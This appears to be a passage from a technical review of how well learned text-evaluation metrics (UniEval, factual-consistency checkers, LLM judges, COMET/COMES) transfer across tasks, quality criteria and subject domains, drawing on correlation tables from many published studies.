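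In the controlled-generation data, a language model continues an opening on a set topic, such as science or politics. There is no article or reference text, so Ni'mah and colleagues gave UniEval the topic's name and a list of related keywords as the reference. Otherwise they kept the setup for summaries. They also removed punctuation and numbers from the texts before scoring, which probably made fluency harder to judge.

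The result of 0.006 may be due to the scorer or to the test, which was certainly difficult. BERTScore reached only 0.054, and CTRLEval, a metric designed for controlled generation, only 0.086. In the largest dataset, all four systems were variants of the same GPT-2 model, and people saw little difference in fluency between them. No system won more than 60% of its comparisons with any other.

The results for relevance were different. People preferred the variant with the most topic control over plain GPT-2 in 95% of comparisons. BERTScore rated that variant higher in 69% and UniEval in 52%, which is close to chance. UniEval may have missed the difference because it had learned relevance by comparing summaries with other summaries, and a list of keywords looks nothing like a summary.

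### How far each task is from summaries

One study found that UniEval transfers and the other found that it doesn't, but they tested very different kinds of transfer. The table compares their results with Ke and colleagues' result on dialogue. It includes BERTScore as a baseline for each task because the raw correlations aren't comparable across datasets.

| Task | What UniEval compares the text with | What people rated | UniEval, summary version | BERTScore | Difference |
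| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | the article or a reference summary | coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | 0.474 | 0.225 | +0.249 |
| Data descriptions | a reference description | naturalness, informativeness | 0.282 | 0.172 | +0.110 |
| Dialogue replies | the conversation and a fact to use | naturalness, coherence, engagingness, groundedness | 0.315 | 0.273 | +0.042 |
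| Controlled generation | a topic and keywords | mainly fluency and relevance | 0.006 | 0.054 | −0.048 |

UniEval's lead over BERTScore shrinks from row to row, and the tasks also become less like its training. For data descriptions, both questions closely resemble ones used in training, and the reference is ordinary English with the same content as a good answer.

The naturalness question in dialogue is familiar to a scorer trained on summaries, but "coherence" means that a reply is a sensible next turn rather than that the parts of a summary fit together. Engagingness has no counterpart in the summary task. Groundedness (whether the reply uses the given fact) resembles consistency, but a reply can be consistent with a fact without using it. The replies are also shorter, averaging about 23 words compared with 64 for the summaries in SummEval.

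For controlled generation, the questions stayed the same, but the material to compare against was no longer ordinary text. The ratings also changed, because people judged relevance with a yes or no. Reusing a familiar question is evidently not enough if the rest of the input is unfamiliar.

I wouldn't rely much on the exact order, because there are only four tasks, the figures come from different teams, and it is easy to rank tasks by distance once you know the results.

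### More distant tasks

The widest test of the summary version comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, who used it as a baseline on seven tasks. These are its Spearman correlations:

| Task | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.475 |
| Short stories | 0.445 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.418 |
| Data-to-text (WebNLG) | 0.384 |
| Chinese-English translation | 0.219 |
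| Maths problems | 0.198 |
| Following general instructions | 0.160 |

The figure for long answers doesn't measure agreement with people, because Jiang and colleagues took the ratings for that task from GPT-4. The result on stories is surprisingly high. In *DeltaScore*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) also found UniEval fairly competitive on stories after rewording its questions. However, they describe it as trained on both summaries and dialogue, so their result may not come from the summary version. Both teams' story data include simple stories of about five sentences, roughly the length of a news summary, and the fluency and coherence questions apply to them with little change.

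The low results on maths and instructions are less surprising. A solution can be fluent, closely resemble the reference and still be wrong because of one arithmetic mistake. UniEval did learn to detect changed numbers, but only by comparing them with a news article that contained the right number.

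## Can a scorer trained on one quality measure another?

UniEval learns several qualities, so its results on data descriptions and dialogue don't show what each part of its training contributed. Zhong and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of four qualities and calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and people's ratings of all four. Every model graded the same SummEval summaries, so the task stays the same.

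| Model trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | **0.546** | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | **0.472** | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | **0.433** | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | **0.463** |

The bold cells on the diagonal show how well each model measures the quality it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it measures other qualities. Comparisons are best made within a column, since each column uses a single set of human ratings and some qualities are harder to rate reliably than others. If the models have discriminant validity, each bold value should be clearly the largest in its column.

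The consistency model is clearly the best at measuring consistency, where its agreement with human ratings is 0.472, against 0.337 for the next best model. The coherence model is only slightly better at measuring coherence than the relevance model, which reaches 0.543. The relevance model even agrees with people better on coherence than on relevance. The consistency model scores only 0.176 on coherence, below BERTScore (0.284).

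The training data explain much of this. The incoherent and the irrelevant training summaries both contained sentences from other summaries, so the coherence and relevance models learned to detect sentences that belong to another story. The consistency model learned to detect changed words and numbers. UniEval scores consistency one sentence at a time, so reordering the sentences wouldn't change the consistency score.

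### The same test on dialogue

| Model trained on | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalness | **0.547** | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
| Coherence | 0.468 | **0.607** | 0.474 | 0.235 |
| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | **0.596** | 0.431 |
| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | **0.511** |

The groundedness model is nearly useless for scoring coherence (0.117). It was trained with paraphrased facts as good examples and unrelated facts as bad ones. It never had the preceding conversation as input, so it can't detect when a reply restates a fact accurately but ignores what the other speaker just asked.

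The naturalness model's results are harder to explain. It was also trained without the conversation, on replies with repeated, missing or shuffled words, yet it reaches 0.458 on coherence and 0.528 on engagingness, compared with 0.377 and 0.465 for the dialogue scorer USR. Zhong and colleagues don't make clear whether each model kept its own question and input when they tested it on another quality. If the naturalness model did, it can't have checked whether a reply followed from the conversation, and it would have agreed with people only because they often found the same replies natural, coherent and interesting.

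### Negative transfer

Training one model on several qualities can make it worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. The qualities share the same parameters, so an adjustment that helps the model spot wrong numbers may disturb what it uses to spot stray sentences. Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of training on summaries:

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
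| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate model for each quality | 0.546 | 0.472 | 0.433 | 0.463 |
| One model, all qualities at once | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 |
| One model, one quality after another | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |

Training on everything at once lowered agreement on all four qualities, most of all on coherence. In the sequential version, the model was trained on coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance in that order, and each new stage reused 20% of the earlier data to prevent forgetting. This raised agreement on coherence above that of the separate coherence model, but agreement on consistency and relevance stayed below that of their separate models. Average agreement across the four qualities was still slightly higher for the separate models (0.479 against 0.474).

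Zhong and colleagues credit the improvement to learning basic language features before harder qualities, but that doesn't fit the order very well, because coherence came before fluency. Another possible explanation is that the final stage gave the model more practice at finding stray sentences, since the coherence and relevance data are similar. The order may not be the whole cause, because the amount of training also differed, with 0.2 to 2 passes over the data for each quality in sequential training and 1 to 3 passes in joint training.

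In dialogue, sequential training helped groundedness most, raising it from 0.511 to 0.575, while naturalness fell from 0.547 to 0.514.

### A quality that was not in the training data

Topical-Chat also has ratings of understandability, a quality UniEval's dialogue version was not trained to score. Zhong and colleagues prompted it with the question "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with the ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best USR score. The lead was smaller on Pearson correlation (0.380 against 0.326).

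This result shows that a new question can give useful scores, but it doesn't show that the scores reflect the new word's meaning. The understandability question differs from the naturalness question only in having "an understandable" in place of "a natural". Zhong and colleagues don't report how well the answers to the naturalness question match the understandability ratings. If they match as well as the answers to the understandability question do, the model may just be scoring naturalness again.

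### Can people separate these qualities?

A scorer may mix up two qualities because its human judges do. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) compared people's ratings of different qualities on six tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and data-to-text. Most pairs of qualities had Kendall correlations below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was. On SummEval, experts' ratings of different qualities overlapped much less than crowd workers' did, so the overlap depends partly on who is rating.

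Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, looked at the SummEval experts more closely. Their framework, MetricEval, borrows from the theory of educational testing, which distinguishes validity from reliability (whether a repeated measurement gives the same result). For validity they use a multitrait-multimethod table, a tool from psychology that compares several qualities, each measured in several ways. Here the "methods" are the individual experts. This part of the table compares two of them, using Kendall correlations:

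| | Expert 1, coherence | Expert 1, consistency | Expert 1, relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 2, coherence | **0.79** | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Expert 2, consistency | 0.57 | **0.74** | 0.57 |
| Expert 2, relevance | 0.56 | 0.41 | **0.79** |

High values in the bold cells mean that the experts agree about each quality, which is called convergent validity. The other cells should be lower, as in the UniEval tables. The ratings distinguish consistency from the other qualities fairly well, but the second expert's coherence ratings match the first expert's relevance ratings almost as closely as the first expert's coherence ratings. Fluency is less distinct, since the first expert's fluency ratings agree better with the second expert's relevance ratings (0.74) than with the second expert's fluency ratings (0.53). These figures appear to be based on the average ratings of only 17 systems, so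 small differences may be noise.

Xiao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which estimates the hidden qualities behind a set of ratings. A model with four separate qualities fitted the data well, but coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86. The researchers suspect that the experts were partly rating the same characteristic under two names. Systems that choose content well may also usually organise it well, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is true.

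### How much does the overlap explain?

These estimates give a rough way to interpret the UniEval matrix. A scorer that responds only to relevance should still agree somewhat with coherence ratings, because relevance and coherence ratings are correlated. The expected correlation is the scorer's correlation with relevance multiplied by the correlation between relevance and coherence, which is 0.463 × 0.86, or about 0.40. Each off-diagonal cell in the table shows the actual correlation, with the expected one in brackets.

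| Model trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | – | 0.337 (0.28) | 0.324 (0.31) | 0.418 (0.47) |
| Consistency | 0.176 (0.24) | – | 0.366 (0.32) | 0.176 (0.30) |
| Fluency | 0.324 (0.24) | 0.276 (0.29) | – | 0.236 (0.23) |
| Relevance | 0.543 (0.40) | 0.324 (0.30) | 0.340 (0.25) | – |

Ten of the twelve cells are within 0.1 of the expected value. Most of the apparent transfer between qualities could therefore come from the overlap in people's ratings, without the models learning anything about the second quality. The biggest exception is the relevance model on coherence, which scores about 0.14 above the expected value. Relevance and coherence are also the pair with almost the same training data, so in this case a skill seems to have carried over.

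This is only an approximation, because Xiao and colleagues' estimates remove the noise from individual raters, while Zhong and colleagues' correlations include it. The two papers also group the summaries differently.

*Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that some high correlations between metrics and individual qualities of summaries are spurious.

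### Damaging one quality at a time

A more direct test is to damage a single quality of a text and see which scores fall. Sai and colleagues wrote 34 rules for this, covering 18 qualities. One rule tests adequacy in translation by changing "It will rain on Monday" to "It will not rain on Monday". Another tests coherence in summaries by reordering the sentences. Other rules make harmless changes, such as replacing "2 hours" with "two hours", which shouldn't lower the score.

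Fifteen annotators rated how badly each kind of change altered a text. Sai and colleagues then compared the drop in the human score h with the drop in the metric's score f, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

deviation = (h(damaged) − h(original)) − (f(damaged) − f(original)).

Suppose adding "not" lowers the human score from 1 to 0.2 but the metric's score only from 0.95 to 0.90 (invented numbers). The deviation is −0.80 − (−0.05), or −0.75, so the metric's score reflects little of the damage. A deviation of zero means both scores fell by the same amount.

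In a test of 25 metrics, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the best by correlation, but they largely missed negations and changed names or numbers in translations. Most metrics for summaries failed to detect reordered or repeated sentences. In data-to-text, most failed to detect missing names or added random text. The metrics had already correlated poorly with individual qualities, with 228 of 271 correlations below 0.3.

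Most of these metrics give one overall score, so the test mainly shows whether they notice damage. It can't show whether a score labelled "coherence" ignores a grammatical mistake. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested that on LLM judges. They damaged 1,000 texts in 18 ways and asked for separate scores on 11 qualities. These are some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores:

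| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |

The coherence score hardly changed when the sentences were in the wrong order, but it fell by 2.91 when the facts were wrong. Wrong facts lowered the grammar score by nearly as much, although the sentences were still grammatical. GPT-4 detected more of the damage to the quality it was scoring, but it was even worse at ignoring damage to other qualities. Prometheus, a judge fine-tuned on grades from GPT-4, barely distinguished the qualities. More detailed definitions and instructions to consider only one quality didn't reliably help.

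Newer judges have similar problems. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on small edits that changed one part of a text's meaning and on edits that changed only its style. The judges scored 0.945 for staying stable when the style changed, but only 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They usually noticed when a claim became broader, but mostly missed when it became more strongly worded.

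### Useful transfer or a general impression?

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges grade five qualities, including correctness and style. Most of the qualities had correlations above 0.93 with each other. At that level, five scores carry little more information than one. But high correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because a strong writer may do well on everything. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore adjusted the grades of student essays for the writers' overall ability before looking for one. A modest halo effect remained, and on the matched essays no LLM judge had a stronger one than the more affected of the two human raters.

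When a scorer trained on one quality agrees closely with human ratings of another, the result is more convincing if the agreement is higher than the correlation between human ratings of the two qualities predicts and the scorer's training explains it. The relevance model meets both conditions for coherence, but probably only when the problem is stray sentences. Neither the relevance model nor the coherence model was trained on summaries with the right sentences in the wrong order, so each would need to be tested on deliberately reordered summaries before being trusted to detect that problem.

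The naturalness model's agreement on engagingness has much weaker support because it depends on unnatural replies also being dull, as they often were in Topical-Chat. If every system in a new test writes fluent English, the model has no way to tell which replies are dull. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a similar split among scorers of written reasoning. Scorers for validity and coherence transfer well to each other, but one trained to judge whether a step helps reach the answer often fails to detect invalid steps.

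A general impression may be enough for choosing the better of two systems, but it is much less useful for finding out what is wrong with one of them. Xiao and colleagues found that the coherence score from G-Eval, run with GPT-4, correlated at 0.65 with experts' ratings of coherence but at 0.75 with their ratings of both fluency and relevance. SummaQA, an older metric that uses a summary to answer questions about the article, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues consider SummaQA the more desirable measure of consistency, even though G-Eval's consistency score agreed slightly better with the experts.

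## Do checkers of factual consistency in summaries work on other grounded text?

Of the qualities UniEval learned, consistency was the easiest to tell apart from the others. It is also a good candidate for transfer, because the question "Does this source support this statement?" applies equally to a summary, a paraphrase, a chatbot's reply, or an answer that a system writes after looking up documents (retrieval-augmented generation). Researchers use the term "grounded text" for text that has to agree with a given source.

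In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) judge consistency only against the source, even if the source is wrong. Their examples show that summaries and chatbot replies can contain similar errors. One summary says the activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 87, but the article gives her age as 92. A chatbot dates a skateboarding trick to the 1960s, but its source gives no date.

### Three ways to train a checker

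Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker called FactCC on artificial errors. Their correct examples were sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles and paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. They made incorrect examples with simple rules that negated sentences or swapped numbers, names or pronouns. For example, "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted", and a $12.6 million debt became one of $3.45 million. They then fine-tuned BERT on about a million pairs, each made up of an article and a sentence.

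On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with consistent and inconsistent sentences weighted equally. BERT models trained on general inference data or on Wikipedia fact-checking reached about 52%, barely better than guessing. However, Kryściński and colleagues had removed from both training sets the "neutral" pairs, in which the source neither supports nor contradicts the statement. Invented details fall into this category, so the removal may have put the two models at a disadvantage. FactCC's mistakes mostly involved errors of common sense, which are hard to produce with rules.

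CTC, by Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, works word by word. To make training data, they blanked out part of a text and had BART fill the gap without seeing the source. The new words count as unsupported, while the words of a paraphrase count as supported. The trained model gives each of a text's N words a score α between 0 and 1 for how well the source supports it, and the consistency score is the average:

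consistency = (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N) / N.

Suppose that in "Schlafly died aged 87", the wrong age scores 0.1 and the other three words score 0.9 each (invented numbers). The average is 0.70. If the same wrong age scores 0.1 in a 20-word sentence whose other words all score 0.9, the average is 0.86. A single false number therefore lowers the average less in a longer text.

For dialogue, Deng and colleagues add the word scores up instead of averaging them, because a good reply should bring in plenty of relevant information. A checker that only looks for unsupported statements would accept "I don't know". On one dialogue dataset, adding the scores up raised the correlation with ratings of how interesting the replies were from 0.18 to 0.53. CTC does well on both summaries and dialogue, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because Deng and colleagues trained separate models for each.

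The third approach uses human ratings. Clark and colleagues (2023), in *SEAHORSE*, had trained raters judge 96,645 summaries in six languages. The summaries came from eight models and from human writers, and covered news articles and how-to guides. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to six questions:

- Is the summary comprehensible?
- Is it free of needless repetition?
- Is it grammatical?
- Can all its information be attributed to the article?
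- Does it capture the main ideas?
- Is it concise?

Clark and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters, for each question. Each copy takes the article and the summary and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

They measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new summaries from the same collection, AUC ranged from 0.80 for main ideas to 0.98 for repetition, and was 0.85 for attribution.

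The attribution model also worked on languages it hadn't been tuned on. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, collected mFACE, a dataset of ratings of news summaries in 45 languages. The SEAHORSE model's AUC for attribution on mFACE was 0.81, against 0.82 for a model trained on mFACE itself. Both datasets define attribution the same way. SEAHORSE has no exact counterpart to mFACE's informativeness rating, so Clark and colleagues used the conciseness model instead. Its AUC was 0.74, against 0.80 for the mFACE model. This supports the idea that a model transfers better when raters answered the same question in both datasets.

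### Results on the TRUE collection

Honovich and colleagues combined 11 existing datasets and converted their labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent". Five contain news summaries. Three contain dialogue with replies that draw on Wikipedia passages. FEVER and VitaminC pair short claims with evidence from Wikipedia. PAWS pairs sentences that use nearly the same words but may differ in meaning. The collection has no data-to-text examples and no answers from retrieval-augmented systems. Its closest task to checking such answers is checking a claim against a Wikipedia passage.

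The table gives the AUC of FactCC, the SEAHORSE attribution model and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Honovich and colleagues trained the T5 model only on inference data, to decide whether one text follows from another. Source lengths are in tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Median source length | FactCC | SEAHORSE | T5, inference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRANK | summaries | 671 | 550 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
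| SummEval | summaries | 1,600 | 367 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MNBM | summaries | 2,500 | 287 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | summaries | 235 | 325 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| QAGS, XSum | summaries | 239 | 339 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 836 | 23 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Q² | dialogue | 1,088 | 21 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| DialFact | dialogue | 8,689 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
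| FEVER | fact verification | 18,209 | 44 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| VitaminC | fact verification | 63,054 | 26 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 8,000 | 21 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

FactCC averages 0.71 on summaries and 0.61 on everything else. On all three dialogue sets, it does worse than a measure of word overlap between the reply and its source. FactCC was trained to spot swapped names and numbers in news sentences, which evidently didn't help much on other kinds of text.

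The SEAHORSE model transfers much better, averaging 0.88 on summaries and 0.84 on the other six datasets. Its lead over the inference model disappears outside summaries, where both average about 0.84. There, SEAHORSE does better on dialogue (0.84 against 0.78) but worse on fact verification and paraphrase (0.84 against 0.89). The columns come from two papers whose ROUGE-L figures differ widely on the same datasets, so small gaps between the columns don't mean much.

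SEAHORSE's 0.84 on BEGIN should be read with care, because word overlap alone scores 0.86 there. The unsupported replies in that dataset share much less wording with their sources than the supported ones do. SEAHORSE does worst on VitaminC, which is a harder test. VitaminC pairs each claim with sentences from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia page, where one version supports the claim and the other refutes it. A checker has to notice a small factual difference between very similar texts, and machine-written summaries probably contain fewer examples of this.

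It is unclear why SEAHORSE transfers so much better than FactCC. Training on real errors may work better than training on artificial ones, but the SEAHORSE model is also far larger and was trained on more varied text. Size does make a difference, since average AUC dropped from 0.815 to 0.768 when Honovich and colleagues replaced their 11-billion-parameter inference model with the Large version of T5. That drop is much smaller than the 0.23 gap between SEAHORSE and FactCC outside summaries, but FactCC's base model is even smaller than T5 Large.

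CTC averages 0.76 on TRUE's summaries and 0.84 on its other texts. Honovich and colleagues don't say which texts the version they tested was trained on, so we can't tell from this result whether word-level training on summaries also works on other text.

### Training on several tasks

A developer who wants a general checker can use both summaries and inference data. Clark and colleagues also tested a T5 model tuned on six inference, fact-checking and paraphrase datasets. It averaged 0.97 on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, but all three were in its training data. On datasets it hadn't trained on, it averaged 0.87 for dialogue, slightly better than the SEAHORSE model, and 0.81 for summaries, clearly worse than the SEAHORSE model.

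Aharoni and colleagues built their checker by tuning mT5 on inference data in 15 languages. It averaged 0.82 on TRUE, compared with 0.86 for mT5 tuned on the SEAHORSE ratings. Ratings of summaries were the better training data on average, although nearly half of TRUE's datasets consist of summaries.

AlignScore, by Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), was trained on a mix of tasks, including summarisation and judging whether two texts have similar meanings. They tested it on 22 datasets, 19 of them absent from its training data. With only 355 million parameters, it matched or beat metrics based on ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading models. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) takes a similar approach, pooling inference, summary evaluation and fact verification. Its models outperformed eight earlier methods on another collection of 22 datasets. Given how small AlignScore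 is, variety in training seems to help more than size here. Still, a high average over many datasets can hide a poor result on one of them, as SEAHORSE's overall 0.86 hides its 0.78 on VitaminC.

### The drop from news to medicine

Evidence from within summarisation looks much worse for consistency checkers. In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) cite correlations with human judgement of 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. From these figures, they argue that a metric that works well on news may not work well on other subjects.

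The figures come from *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL summarised 50 texts from each of three fields: news, US legal bills and medical research. Two experts per field (linguists, lawyers or doctors) marked every summary sentence that the source didn't support. Ramprasad and colleagues then compared the share of marked sentences with the scores from four checkers.

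QAFactEval and QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers from the summary and the source. The two SummaC versions use an inference model to compare the summary's sentences with the source's. These are mainly question-answering and inference systems that developers had tested almost entirely on news, so evaluating them doesn't directly test checkers tuned on summaries.

| | News | Legal bills | Medical research |
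| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAFactEval (Spearman) | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval (Spearman) | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS (Spearman) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv (Spearman) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Share of copied three-word sequences (Spearman) | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Unsupported sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Agreement between the experts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

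The medical result is weak evidence against the checkers. The 100 medical summaries contain only about 16 unsupported sentences (0.16 per summary), and Ramprasad and colleagues warn that this makes the result unreliable. The experts also agreed on these summaries only slightly more often than chance would predict, so a checker could hardly be expected to match their judgements.

Ramprasad and colleagues also measured how much of each summary repeats three-word sequences from the source (the row on copying). In every field, this measure matched the experts' judgements more closely than any of the four checkers. Its agreement with the experts fell from 0.61 on news to 0.16 on medicine, almost as steeply as the checkers' did. Counting copied words involves no training on news, so at least part of the drop must come from the test data.

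The legal bills give better evidence of a real decline. Unsupported sentences are nearly as common there as in news, yet the checkers' correlations are only about a third to a half as high. But the bills are about three times as long as the news articles, and the lawyers agreed with each other less than the linguists did, so the subject matter may not be the main cause.

Medical text may be difficult even for a metric designed for it. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) describes a metric for summaries of clinical trials that compares two summaries on whether they report a significant effect. The metric explained only 5% of the variation in human ratings of factual accuracy.

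### When the question stays the same but the text changes

Checkers tuned on summaries seem to transfer usefully to other tasks where the question is the same, if the source is a short passage and the checker has learned from varied, realistic errors. There is much less reason to expect this when the source is long. On TRUE, the best checkers became less accurate as sources grew beyond 200 tokens. The other tasks in that collection have much shorter sources than summarization does, which should make them easier to check. Answers based on several retrieved documents may have longer sources than summaries, which would make them harder to check.

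Length alone doesn't always determine how well a checker works, however. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SummaC-Conv on summaries from several fields. The Kendall correlation between its scores and ratings of accuracy was 0.65 on SummEval and 0.70 on scientific papers, though the papers are over twelve times as long as SummEval's news articles. The correlation was only 0.21 on government reports, which are about as long as the papers, and zero on patents. The figures for papers and reports seem to compare just 12 systems, and the patent figure at most six, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

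The kind of error can affect how well a checker works even when the subject stays the same. Gabriel and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, therefore say that a factuality metric should work across types of error as well as subjects. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found that inference-based checkers correlated about four times as strongly with human judgement on CNN/DailyMail summaries as on XSum summaries. Both datasets cover news, but XSum's one-sentence summaries are worded more freely and contain different errors. FactCC also does worse on XSum summaries in the TRUE results. The SEAHORSE model, whose training data include XSum summaries, does well on both datasets.

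Dialogue also includes statements that don't need a source. One reply in TRUE begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explains what philately is. The opening remark is about the speaker and doesn't need checking, but such remarks can lead a checker to reject the whole reply. Honovich and colleagues examined by hand 62 dialogue replies that at least one of the three best checkers had misjudged, and found this problem in 10 of them. A model is unlikely to learn this exception from ratings of news summaries.

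A developer also can't use a high AUC to decide where to set the cut-off for rejecting a text. Dai and colleagues ran a checker called WeCheck on human-written summaries of news, chats, scientific papers and conversations between doctors and patients, and the spread of scores differed between them. A cut-off that works for news summaries could therefore reject far too many or far too few chatbot replies, even if the checker ranks them well.

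## What do scorers trained on translation show about training on one task?

Translation allows cleaner experiments on transfer than summarisation, because people have rated far more translations than summaries. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects ratings of translations from competing systems. Krubiński and Pecina (2022), in *From COMET to COMES*, count roughly 800,000 rated news translations from these competitions, while the largest sets of rated summaries at the time had tens of thousands of ratings. With so many rated translations, researchers can retrain a scorer repeatedly and test it on subjects missing from its training data.

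### How COMET works

COMET, the best-known scorer trained on these ratings, starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in about 100 languages. It encodes the source sentence, the machine's translation and the human reference separately, turning each into one vector. A small network takes the three vectors and some combinations of them, and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average squared error as small as possible:

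loss = (1/n) · Σ(ŷ − y)²,

where ŷ is COMET's score for a translation, y is the human score, and n is the number of translations. If people gave two translations 0.9 and 0.3 and COMET gave them 0.8 and 0.6 (invented numbers), the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.05.

The human scores come in two kinds. In direct assessment, a rater gives the whole translation a number from 0 to 100. In the newer MQM method, an expert marks each error and its severity, and the marks add up to a score. COMET's developers train some versions on direct assessments and then on the smaller supply of MQM scores. Some versions don't use a reference translation.

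### COMET on news summaries

The same network can also take an article, a machine-written summary and a human-written summary. Krubiński and Pecina tried this on SummEval, using 17 systems. They also trained a version called COMES on SummEval's own ratings. These are system-level Kendall correlations with the experts:

| Scorer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
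| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| COMET | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| COMET, reference-free | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| COMES | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| COMES, trained on translation first | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

COMET was trained only on ratings of translations, yet it measured coherence and relevance better than every metric that Fabbri and colleagues had tested. It did badly on consistency, where its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.24. That means it put 84 of the 136 possible pairs of the 17 systems in the same order as the experts, when guessing would get about 68. The reference-free version of COMET put 117 pairs in the same order as the experts.

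The reference may explain the difference. Most true statements in an article don't appear in its reference summary, so a summary can be consistent with the article and still look wrong when compared with the reference. The reference-free version avoids this problem but may not check facts. It compresses the article into one vector, and its input limit cuts off the end of about half the articles. Summaries that copy heavily from the article tend to get high consistency ratings on SummEval, so the reference-free version may mostly be rewarding summaries that stay close to the article's wording.

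### What training on summaries added

COMES has the same design as COMET but has four outputs, one for each of SummEval's qualities. To test it fairly, Krubiński and Pecina split the 100 articles into ten groups and trained ten models. They trained each model on 80 articles, used ten more to decide when to stop training, and had it score the remaining ten.

They also trained a version on all 100 articles and tested it on the same ones. Its correlation on coherence was 0.94, compared with 0.69 on unseen articles, so the model could memorise the ratings. Starting from the translation-trained COMET reduced this effect, with correlations of 0.81 on the training articles and 0.65 on unseen ones.

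Even with the data split by article, the same 17 systems wrote the summaries for training and testing. COMES could therefore have learned to recognise the systems that the experts liked, which would help on SummEval but not on other datasets. Its results on other datasets are consistent with this. The table covers REALSumm and two sets of ratings from OpenAI researchers, one of news summaries and one of summaries of Reddit posts.

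| Texts | What people rated | COMET | COMET, reference-free | COMES, coherence output | COMES, relevance output | Best ROUGE variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REALSumm, news | facts present | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI, news | overall quality | 0.84 | 0.92 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI, news | coherence | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
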